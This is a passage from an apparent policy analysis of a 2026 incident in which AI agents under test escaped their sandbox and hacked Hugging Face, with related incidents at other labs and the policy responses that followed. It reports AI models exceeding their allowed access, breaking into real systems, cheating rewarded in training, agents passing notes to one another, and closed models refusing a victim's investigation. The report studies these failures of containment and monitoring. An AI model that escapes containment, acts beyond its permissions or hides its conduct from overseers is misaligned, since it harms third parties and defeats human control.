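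The other connection with open weights was a guess. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that it did not know whether the attacker had used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one", and the public knew no more until OpenAI's admission five days later. The guess was reasonable on the evidence Hugging Face had, and the company had no commercial reason to cast suspicion on open-weight models, since sharing them is its business.

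Both guesses wrongly assumed that someone had launched the attack on purpose. As late as 20 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thought his company had caught the agents before the people behind them stepped in. Nobody had ordered the attack, and the models' own developer had reduced their safeguards. The public therefore had five days to discuss the attack as misuse, possibly of open models, before learning that it was a loss-of-control incident involving closed ones.

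In August, OpenAI warned that open models would soon reach comparable capabilities. This may well be true, but the warning concerns future attackers and does not explain how this intrusion happened.

### Similar incidents at other developers

The day before OpenAI admitted that one of its models caused the Hugging Face breach, it described a separate case in which a pre-release model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Other developers then began disclosing their own incidents.

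Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own hacking evaluations and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, as it reported on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

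Anthropic's search had also missed some evaluations. According to its September assessment, the company found a fourth incident in August while collecting records to share with METR. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. AI models had therefore broken into real systems during tests at least six months before the Hugging Face intrusion, but nobody had noticed.

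Meta also said in August that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express.

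The best-documented cases share two factors with the intrusion into Hugging Face. First, testers had switched off safeguards to measure hacking ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports this for both its own incidents and the British one. Second, Anthropic, like OpenAI, learned what its models had done only afterward, in one case about seven months later.

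The cases differ mainly in how the models reached the internet. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, Anthropic's evaluations had a connection left open by mistake, and the British institute had provided one on purpose. A stronger sandbox would therefore have helped most at OpenAI. Anthropic and its partner needed to check the connection before the test began, and the British institute needed tighter limits on what the model could do online. In all three cases, someone watching the agents as they worked could have stepped in.

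## The argument over open weights that followed the intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face gave each side of the dispute over open-weight models an argument. Supporters argue that open models are a defence, because a closed laboratory lost control of its own models, other closed models refused to help the victim investigate, and an open-weight model did the work. Critics argue that the intrusion is a preview, because anyone will soon be able to download models as capable as OpenAI's and strip out the safeguards. The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about which ones matter. Neither argument explains how OpenAI's agents got out, which had nothing to do with published weights.

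Another shock came on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. It is hard to say which event moved the debate, but the dates offer some evidence.

### The debate before OpenAI's admission

Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). On 17 July David Sacks, the investor who advises the White House on AI, used the result to argue against requiring federal approval before a model's release. He wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" and that China would ignore American rules.

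The same day, Dean Ball, who helped design the administration's 2025 plan encouraging open weights and now works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". According to cloudmagazin (2026), he reasoned that if a free rival soon matches every leading model, nobody has much reason to invest billions in the next one. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that he also described a world dominated by open models as "a dystopian hellscape". Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, accepted the economic argument in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* but welcomed the result. He thinks lower profits for the leading laboratories would spread power more widely and leave more time to deal with new capabilities.

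Ball had also predicted that the administration would create regulatory risk around the use of Chinese models. Sacks asked whether he was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain, and a senior Pentagon official called him the industry's "village idiot". Ball replied that he had not been recommending the approach, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). They argued on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

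The plans for restrictions were even older. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. The White House also considered making American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted. Officials who worried about harming innovation blocked both ideas, but some of those officials had since left. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that Kimi K3 was reviving the effort.

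Another old complaint was about distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Developers commonly do this with their own models, but American companies accuse Chinese ones of secretly distilling American models on a huge scale. Before the intrusion, PBS had covered the administration's promise of a crackdown and a House bill on the subject. After Kimi K3 came out, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). It is uncertain how much Moonshot copied, and Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little to the model.

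Restricting open weights would be a poor answer to copying. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that the government's allegations involved fraudulent access to American services and smuggled chips. A company could do both without releasing its weights.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | A British official warns that open models are five to seven months behind | Hacking ability |
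| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, attacker unknown | AI-driven attacks |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | Chinese competition |
| 17 July | Sacks and Ball publish their opposing arguments | Competition and investment |
| 20 July | Reports appear that officials are again considering restrictions | Chinese models |
| **21 July** | **OpenAI admits that its models broke into Hugging Face** | **Loss of control** |
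| 24 July | Companies publish a letter against restrictions | Open models in general |
| 27 July | Nvidia announces the Open Secure AI Alliance | Cyber defence |
| 27 July | Anthropic rejects a ban and asks for mandatory testing | Chips, copying and testing |

People already knew on 16 July that closed models had refused to help Hugging Face and that a Chinese open model had helped. By 20 July this was getting more attention than the attack itself, according to Fortune (2026). The story that open models help defenders therefore took hold while everyone still assumed a criminal was behind the agents. OpenAI's admission then added that a closed laboratory had lost control.

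### Open models as a defence

On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to promote an open letter against restricting open models. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories at first, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, and the list had reached 235 companies by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

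Most of the letter makes the usual economic case for open weights, and adds that businesses can save money by using cheap models for simple tasks. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) presents a version in which the signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need something comparable. They add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, which could go wrong in ways outsiders cannot see.

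That last argument fits the July intrusion well, yet the letter mentions neither the intrusion nor Kimi K3. It includes a full paragraph urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with theft. The drafters evidently had the quarrel over Chinese models in mind, but there is less sign that they were thinking about Hugging Face.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that promise to develop open tools for cyber defence, relied on the intrusion much more openly. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* presents the refusals as proof that defenders need models they can run themselves, and asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The announcement also makes a more useful point, which got less attention, that safety depends on an agent's identity, permissions, isolation and logs as well as its model. Weak isolation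 and poor monitoring were among the causes of the intrusion, so open tools for these would address the problem more directly than open weights do.

Justin Sherman applied the defence argument directly to a ban on Chinese models in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026), published two days after the admission. He reasons that a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. This is the strongest use of the incident against a ban, because it is specific and the company had tried the American models first.

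The example is weaker evidence about open models in general. GLM-5.2 only helped analyze the attack afterwards, but Sherman and others credited it with detecting the attack, which made the model look indispensable. An approved security team could have used a closed model for the analysis, and GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models. Its usefulness is a good reason not to ban models like it, but doesn't help much in deciding whether a company should publish a model as capable as the one that attacked.

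Hugging Face itself drew a narrower lesson than many of its supporters, and passed its complaint about the refusals on to the providers concerned.

### The intrusion as a preview

Safety campaigners had long expected what they call a warning shot, and many saw one in July. Perrigo (2026) explains in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that campaigners worried about what would happen when open models caught up with the closed ones that had carried out the attack. OpenAI could lock away its prototype's weights, but nobody could do the same with a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

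This argument did not depend on the admission. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had warned on 4 June that open models might soon match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). On 20 July, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summed up the shrinking gap with "the cyber-eschaton cometh" (an eschaton is the end of the world) in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). The intrusion gave such warnings a real example.

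There is also good evidence that safeguards on open models are weak. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes that anyone who hosts an open model can bypass whatever safeguards it has.

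However, OpenAI had switched off its own safeguards, so they did not distinguish its closed models from open ones in July. As a preview of open models, the intrusion mainly shows what a capable agent can do without safeguards. It is less informative about how people would misuse such an agent, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack.

Lambert replies to the campaigners that a ban could not keep downloadable models away from criminals. He thinks that publishing even Claude Mythos would have done fairly little damage in July, though he expects stronger models to be more dangerous. He wants open models to stay several months behind closed ones, and he fears that heavy regulation would make people think the danger had passed. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if America gave up on open models, the rest of the world would use Chinese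 ones, so the government should pay American laboratories to develop safer open models.

Some safety campaigners focused on losing control of AI rather than on open weights. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). They asked Washington to build international tools for slowing AI development if it began to move beyond human control, a danger that exists whoever holds a model's weights.

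### Anthropic's middle position

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that did not sign the industry letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them.

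His greater fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and the worst model might be one that a government trained in secret. He therefore asked for tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

To address misuse, he proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. He conceded that open models may be riskier but wanted tests to settle the question. Smaller companies' less capable models would be exempt.

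This is a sensible way out of an argument over categories, and it would treat a weak open model more leniently than a strong closed one. But Amodei admits that testing would have to be global, which requires China's agreement. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, while Sacks was arguing that Beijing would never accept such constraints.

The other weakness is that the intrusion itself happened during a test of hacking ability. Anthropic's own models had also broken into real systems during tests, and more testing without rules on containment could lead to more such incidents. A duty to test before release also might not have covered OpenAI's prototype, which was internal.

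### The interests behind the arguments

Sacks attributed the laboratories' warnings to commercial motives, writing on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". There is some evidence for this. One source close to the administration told Axios that the laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Both companies were preparing to go public.

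Both companies publicly opposed a ban. In August, Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture on a podcast where another investor also criticised Anthropic. Amodei then wrote that his company tries to make proposals that slow the largest developers and exempt smaller ones. Sacks objected that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers, and would create a queue for model approvals. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, sided with Amodei on the general point, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

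OpenAI's position was the least clear. The day after its admission, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described it as warning policymakers about powerful open models. In the same article, a spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but a reason for a national framework. By the end of that week OpenAI had signed the industry letter, which does not commit anyone to publishing a model.

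Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, thinks this kind of manoeuvring has spoiled the whole debate, and in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) he accuses all sides of it. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia gains when many companies too small to make their own chips train and run models. Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models, and he reports that it asked OpenAI for $100 million after the intrusion, which looked to him like a gift to that platform. He includes academics like himself, who need open models for their research, and discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind.

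Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, is similarly sceptical of the signatories. She suggests that OpenAI may have opposed a ban because, after the trouble Anthropic had in June, it did not want the government deciding which models companies could offer.

Artzi's charge convincingly describes who spoke and how loudly, but it cannot show who is right, and he does not claim that it does. He calls the safety concerns valid and also thinks that open models could limit the concentration of power. He finds no serious discussion of who would pay to train open models, or of how far Chinese industrial policy supports them. The safety dispute also depends on whether open models are close behind closed ones and whether access to them helps defenders most, and evidence can at least partly test both claims.

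### How far behind open models are

The best-known estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July before OpenAI's admission. The institute gave open and closed models the same hacking tests, found the closed model that each open one matched, and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February on 70 short tasks. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched a closed model from November 2025. By this measure, it was four to seven months behind, while open models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025.

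AISI acknowledged that it had tested models on only a few simulated networks, without active defenders, and that it had not tried to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. A gap measured in months also doesn't show how much models improved in that time. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its figures do not predict how soon open models will make similar jumps.

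In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July and updated in August, the two governments' institutes found Kimi K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2 and well below the leading closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

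The difference was larger in a test of writing attacks on the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest closed models managed to run their own code, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

On this evidence, an open model probably could not have repeated the whole intrusion in July 2026, particularly the escape through an unknown flaw. Parts of it required less skill, since an agent that finds a working password does not need to write an exploit. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. The institutes did not use its results to estimate how many months behind it was. Lambert estimated that its general ability was three to five months behind, while thezvi's *On Kimi K3* estimated at least four months and probably six.

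The campaigners are right that the lag is short, though their opponents can fairly say that it still existed in July. Estimates of the lag go out of date quickly. Hedlin was still citing the July one in September, when newer open models had already appeared.

### Whether access helps defenders more

The claim that broad access favours defenders is much harder to test. The industry letter offers no data for it, and Amodei offers none for his reply that the opposite is "at least as likely". The Hugging Face investigation is one case of broad access helping defenders, but there is no comparable count of attacks that used open models, because investigators often cannot identify an attacker's model.

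There is reason to expect defenders to have some advantage in software. A program's maintainers can use AI to find flaws, fix them and send the fixes to every user, as the PHP developers did in October. But the audits that found the PHP flaws used closed models. Users also take time to install fixes, and an attacker needs only one machine that hasn't been updated.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can fix their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. This is probably the best case for keeping the most capable models closed for a while. But it depends on defenders getting that access, and in July Hugging Face did not. If open releases are to be delayed to help defenders, closed laboratories therefore need to give those defenders access before an emergency.

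Amodei's example is biology, where he expects attackers to have a large advantage. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. If he is right, a model whose hacking ability is reasonably safe to publish could still be too dangerous because of its ability to help weaponize viruses. His example weakens the letter's broader suggestion that openness makes AI safer, but it does not refute the letter's claims about cybersecurity.

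### How much the intrusion changed

Journalists disagreed about the cause of the industry's campaign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* attributes it to the shock of Kimi K3. Perrigo sees it as an effort to stop the government from cracking down on open models after the OpenAI hack. Artzi cites both events.

Kimi K3 was probably the main cause of the argument. The proposals for restrictions, the accusations of copying and Sacks's attack on closed laboratories all came before the admission and were about Chinese competition. The New York Times later reported that the administration's options included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers. These make sense as a response to Kimi K3, but hardly at all as a response to OpenAI's mistakes. A letter like the one of 24 July would probably have appeared even without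 the intrusion.

The intrusion mostly affected the arguments over open weights. It gave defenders of open models their most persuasive example, and the Alliance would have been harder to promote without it. It also gave safety campaigners a real case in place of a prediction, and made the question of control inside closed laboratories more urgent. It may have raised officials' fears about cybersecurity from 16 July onwards, but the public record is not enough to separate that effect from Kimi K3's.

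The campaign seems to have worked, at least for a time. The administration backed away from the harsher options after the industry's outcry, according to The Decoder. In August it left open models out of its framework for testing advanced AI, Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In late September, Hedlin wrote that the question of what to do about open models was getting surprisingly little attention.

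Public opinion on open-weight models is unclear, because no pollster appears to have asked about them. Two American polls from before the intrusion covered AI rules in general. In April, Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if the United States lost its lead. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported that likely voters preferred required safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent. That preference is closer to Amodei's position than to Sacks's, but the institute campaigns for AI safety, and the question did not cover who may publish a model's weights.

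## What governments did after July 2026, measured against the causes

Within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, American officials had responded to the intrusion into Hugging Face with a bill in the House of Representatives, demands from fifteen state attorneys general, and a federal testing scheme for advanced models. By December 2026 none of these had produced a binding federal rule. The bill and the testing scheme both came from work that began before the intrusion was public, and neither addresses its causes well. Neither clearly covers a model that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI prototype that did most of the damage.

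### The shutdown bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after the admission. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the intrusion and to the June standoff over Anthropic's models, when the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to get them switched off. But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The bill was already drafted, and the sponsors added the intrusion to their case for it afterwards.

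The bill would make large AI companies keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. If the department decided that one had occurred, it could order the company to slow the model down or switch it off. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Companies could ask the department to reconsider an order, and later go to court, but the order would stay in force while the department decided.

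The duties apply to a company that offers a model to others through a hosted service and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The model must have cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. OpenAI easily qualifies. But the bill counts an event as an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so the company would have had a good argument that it had nothing to report. The government could answer that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", which is probably broad enough to cover the case.

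The bill might have required a report on the warning signs from May. That month, agents in OpenAI's training runs reached the internet when they were not supposed to, and training does not clearly count as testing. The bill treats it as a loss of control when a model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, for example by changing safety restrictions without permission. One OpenAI team knew what had happened by late May, so a report could have been due around mid-June, about a month before the break-in. This depends on the department accepting that the bill covers models still in training, which the text leaves open.

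The power to order a shutdown would have added little in July. OpenAI was able to shut its agents down, but for more than a week it didn't know what they had done. It shut them down once it found out. The bill would let the government order a shutdown, but it doesn't require companies to monitor their agents or contain them properly, so it wouldn't make anyone more likely to notice when a shutdown was needed.

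Reports under the bill would also be exempt from freedom of information laws, although the department would have to explain any shutdown order to Congress. The NTSB publishes its findings on air crashes, and competitors learn from them, but under this bill other AI developers might not find out what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

The bill as written does not cover open-weight models. Rep. Ted Lieu confirmed this on 6 August and explained that a developer cannot fix a model after people have downloaded and changed it, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He did not rule out bringing open models into an alert system later. The department would have to update the bill's main definitions every year and consider how a model's weights are made available, so it might be able to extend the duties to open-weight models without a new law.

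Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill in 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Letters, a subpoena and calls for hearings

Two letters that became public on 3 August dealt with the causes more directly. The first came from Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House subcommittee for cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked OpenAI only for a briefing, but they raised the failure of the test environment and OpenAI's failure to detect the intrusion in real time. They also noted that safeguards can stop defenders from using a model to investigate an attack, a problem the Kill Switch Act does not address.

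The other letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), came from fifteen Republican state attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania. They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, including those on its internal investigation and any earlier unauthorised access by its models, and to protect employees who report problems. They also demanded that it stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it shows that it can run them "in a controlled and responsible way". They suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, but did not say which conduct might have broken which law.

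The demand from the attorneys general addressed what OpenAI had been doing more directly than any other official demand, but a court would have to decide whether they could enforce it. Alabama went further on 24 August with a subpoena, which OpenAI cannot simply ignore, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

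On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of House members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents. The same day, he and a smaller group asked Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies (Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). OpenAI answered on 31 August by pointing to its public reports, a conference presentation and the reviews by METR and Redwood Research. Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. He was also "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). His concern about scope is fair because the outside reviewers had examined only one week in July, and staff had missed the first signs in May and June.

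### The White House framework

The Trump administration finished its scheme for testing advanced models in the first days of August. Trump's executive order of 2 June had told agencies to design the framework by 1 August, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explained at the time in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). It was therefore a coincidence that the scheme was finished less than two weeks after OpenAI's admission, though *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) noted how closely it followed the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

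Officials presented the framework to companies at the White House on 4 August but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The threshold that determines which models it covers is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The public therefore knows about the framework only through people who attended the meetings or spoke to those who did.

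The government's voluntary review program reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government may review a model for 30 days before release, with limited access, a high-security environment, and detailed logs of who used it. OpenAI could have used precautions like these in July. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, so it would have had no reason to submit it. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

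*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework leaves out open-weight models in general, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for those made by American companies. The difference matters little in practice, because Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer for American testing whether or not they are exempt. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

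The exemption may not last. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Critics on the left and right objected more to the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, accepted that the government might classify the tests but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request for the document.

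The June order also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, as described in Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. This would help against misuse, but it is hard to apply to a loss-of-control incident, because the main American hacking law punishes intentional access and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

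### The ban that did not come

The administration was also debating Chinese open-weight models during this period. Kimi K3 had revived the idea of a ban before OpenAI admitted anything. The White House chief of staff and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce spent weeks on the issue, according to the New York Times report summarised by The Decoder. They discussed sanctions, trade restrictions and which models federal agencies should be allowed to use.

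In July, people close to the discussions told Axios that an outright ban was less likely than slower pressure through procurement rules, threats of blacklisting, and public campaigns aimed at companies that use Chinese models. The campaigns might focus on hidden backdoors and weak security. By August the administration had set aside the harsher options, and industry officials expected nothing drastic before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's planned visit in September.

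The U.S. government praised ordinary distillation but kept a narrower threat of sanctions and blacklisting for large-scale covert distillation through fake accounts, Axios reported. The Commerce Department was also formally investigating whether Chinese companies, including Moonshot, had gained access to advanced American chips, but talks about blacklisting Moonshot were only preliminary, according to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*.

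These threats may not lead to much. A government committee approved blacklisting the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but by June 2026 the administration still had not done it, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The article attributes the delay to fear of raising tensions with Beijing, a reason unrelated to the merits of open weights.

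None of these measures would have made OpenAI's tests safer, and a ban would have hampered Hugging Face's investigation. The proposals respond to commercial competition, alleged copying and fears about Chinese technology, so it would be unfair to judge them as responses to the intrusion unless someone cites it to support them.

### Which measure acts on which factor

The table lists the eight contributing factors alongside the main American measures and the change at OpenAI that is easiest to assess. "Yes" means the measure would have affected the factor if it had been in force and OpenAI had followed it.

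| Contributing factor | Shutdown bill | Attorneys general's demand | White House framework | Limits on Chinese open models | OpenAI's new monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards switched off for the test | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Training that rewarded cheating | No | No | No | No | No |
| No acceptable way to give up | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agents sharing information | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
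| Weak containment | No | Yes | Only near release | No | No |
| Staff missing early signs | Possibly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Late detection | No | Yes | Only near release | No | Yes |
| Hugging Face's own weaknesses | No | No | No | No | No |

The attorneys general's demand matches the most causes, but crudely, because a company that runs no hacking tests cannot lose control of one. It only partly addresses the sharing of information because it would not have covered the agents that left one another notes during training. Its protection for employees who report problems might have helped staff who saw the early signs, but the record suggests that they misunderstood those signs rather than feared reporting them.

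Stopping the tests would also have had a drawback, because a developer that never tests a model's hacking ability may release it without knowing what it can do. OpenAI learned how much its ordinary safeguards help only by running the test again. The most useful part of the demand is therefore the condition that the tests could resume once OpenAI showed it could control them. The attorneys general did not say who would judge that or by what standard.

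The White House framework addresses containment and detection only for models under review, and someone would have to watch the logs. It may also lead to more hacking tests, which could add to the danger that the intrusion exposed if their barriers are as weak as OpenAI's. The framework is still a hazard-level measure, because finding out what a model can do before release lowers the general risk of AI-driven hacking. The shutdown bill is also a hazard-level measure, apart from its possible effect on the warning signs in May.

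No government measure addresses the rewards for cheating in training. Only the attorneys general's demand would have dealt with the lack of a way to give up on an impossible task, and only by stopping the tests altogether. These two factors shaped the agents' behaviour most directly, but officials could hardly write a precise rule about either yet. Congress had the same difficulty with the captain's mistake after the Colgan crash. Requiring AI developers to test for cheating and report the results might be a workable start.

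Hugging Face's weaknesses leave a smaller gap than the bottom row suggests, because the company has already rebuilt part of its systems on its own initiative and has strong commercial reasons to fix the rest.

### Models used inside a company

Most proposals for regulating AI apply when a company releases a model, because that is when the public is exposed to it. The intrusion showed that outsiders can be harmed before release. The shutdown bill covers technology based on what it cost to develop rather than whether it has been released, which gives the department some room to include internal models. But the bill covers companies based on what they sell to others, and it excludes incidents during testing. Lieu compared the bill to car crash tests and described a company finding a flaw "after you complete your model".

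California is the main exception. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to send the state summaries of their assessments. The law therefore already covered OpenAI's internal use when its agents escaped, assuming the prototype was large enough to count. It didn't prevent the intrusion because it requires developers to describe their precautions but sets no standard for them. It is also aimed at catastrophes, and the damage at Hugging Face fell far below its thresholds.

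The EU's AI Act is weaker here because it exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, so OpenAI must assess its risks and report serious incidents, but the prototype probably fell outside the Act. The European Commission's power to fine developers began on 2 August, soon after OpenAI's admission, but EU lawmakers had fixed that date two years earlier.

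A federal law could remove the state rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a general AI bill that would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave alone those on how people use them, according to ArcaMax. That distinction would be a problem after July, because rules on internal testing are rules on development. Unless such a bill included its own provisions on internal models, it would leave fewer protections than before. By August, disputes over state powers had stalled the Obernolte-Trahan bill, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), an AI training company.

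### Who checks the companies' changes

Of the measures taken, OpenAI's new monitoring most clearly fits the intrusion, because it directly addresses the late detection. OpenAI also locked away the prototype's weights, and Anthropic searched its old evaluations and disclosed what it found.

These changes came within weeks, faster than any regulator could have ordered them, and the people who made them knew the systems. But the public has to take most of them on trust. METR and Redwood Research saw transcripts because OpenAI invited them, and OpenAI set the period they could examine. OpenAI had switched off other safeguards for tests that staff considered urgent, and no law requires it to keep the monitoring running or to tell anyone if it switches that off for the same reason.

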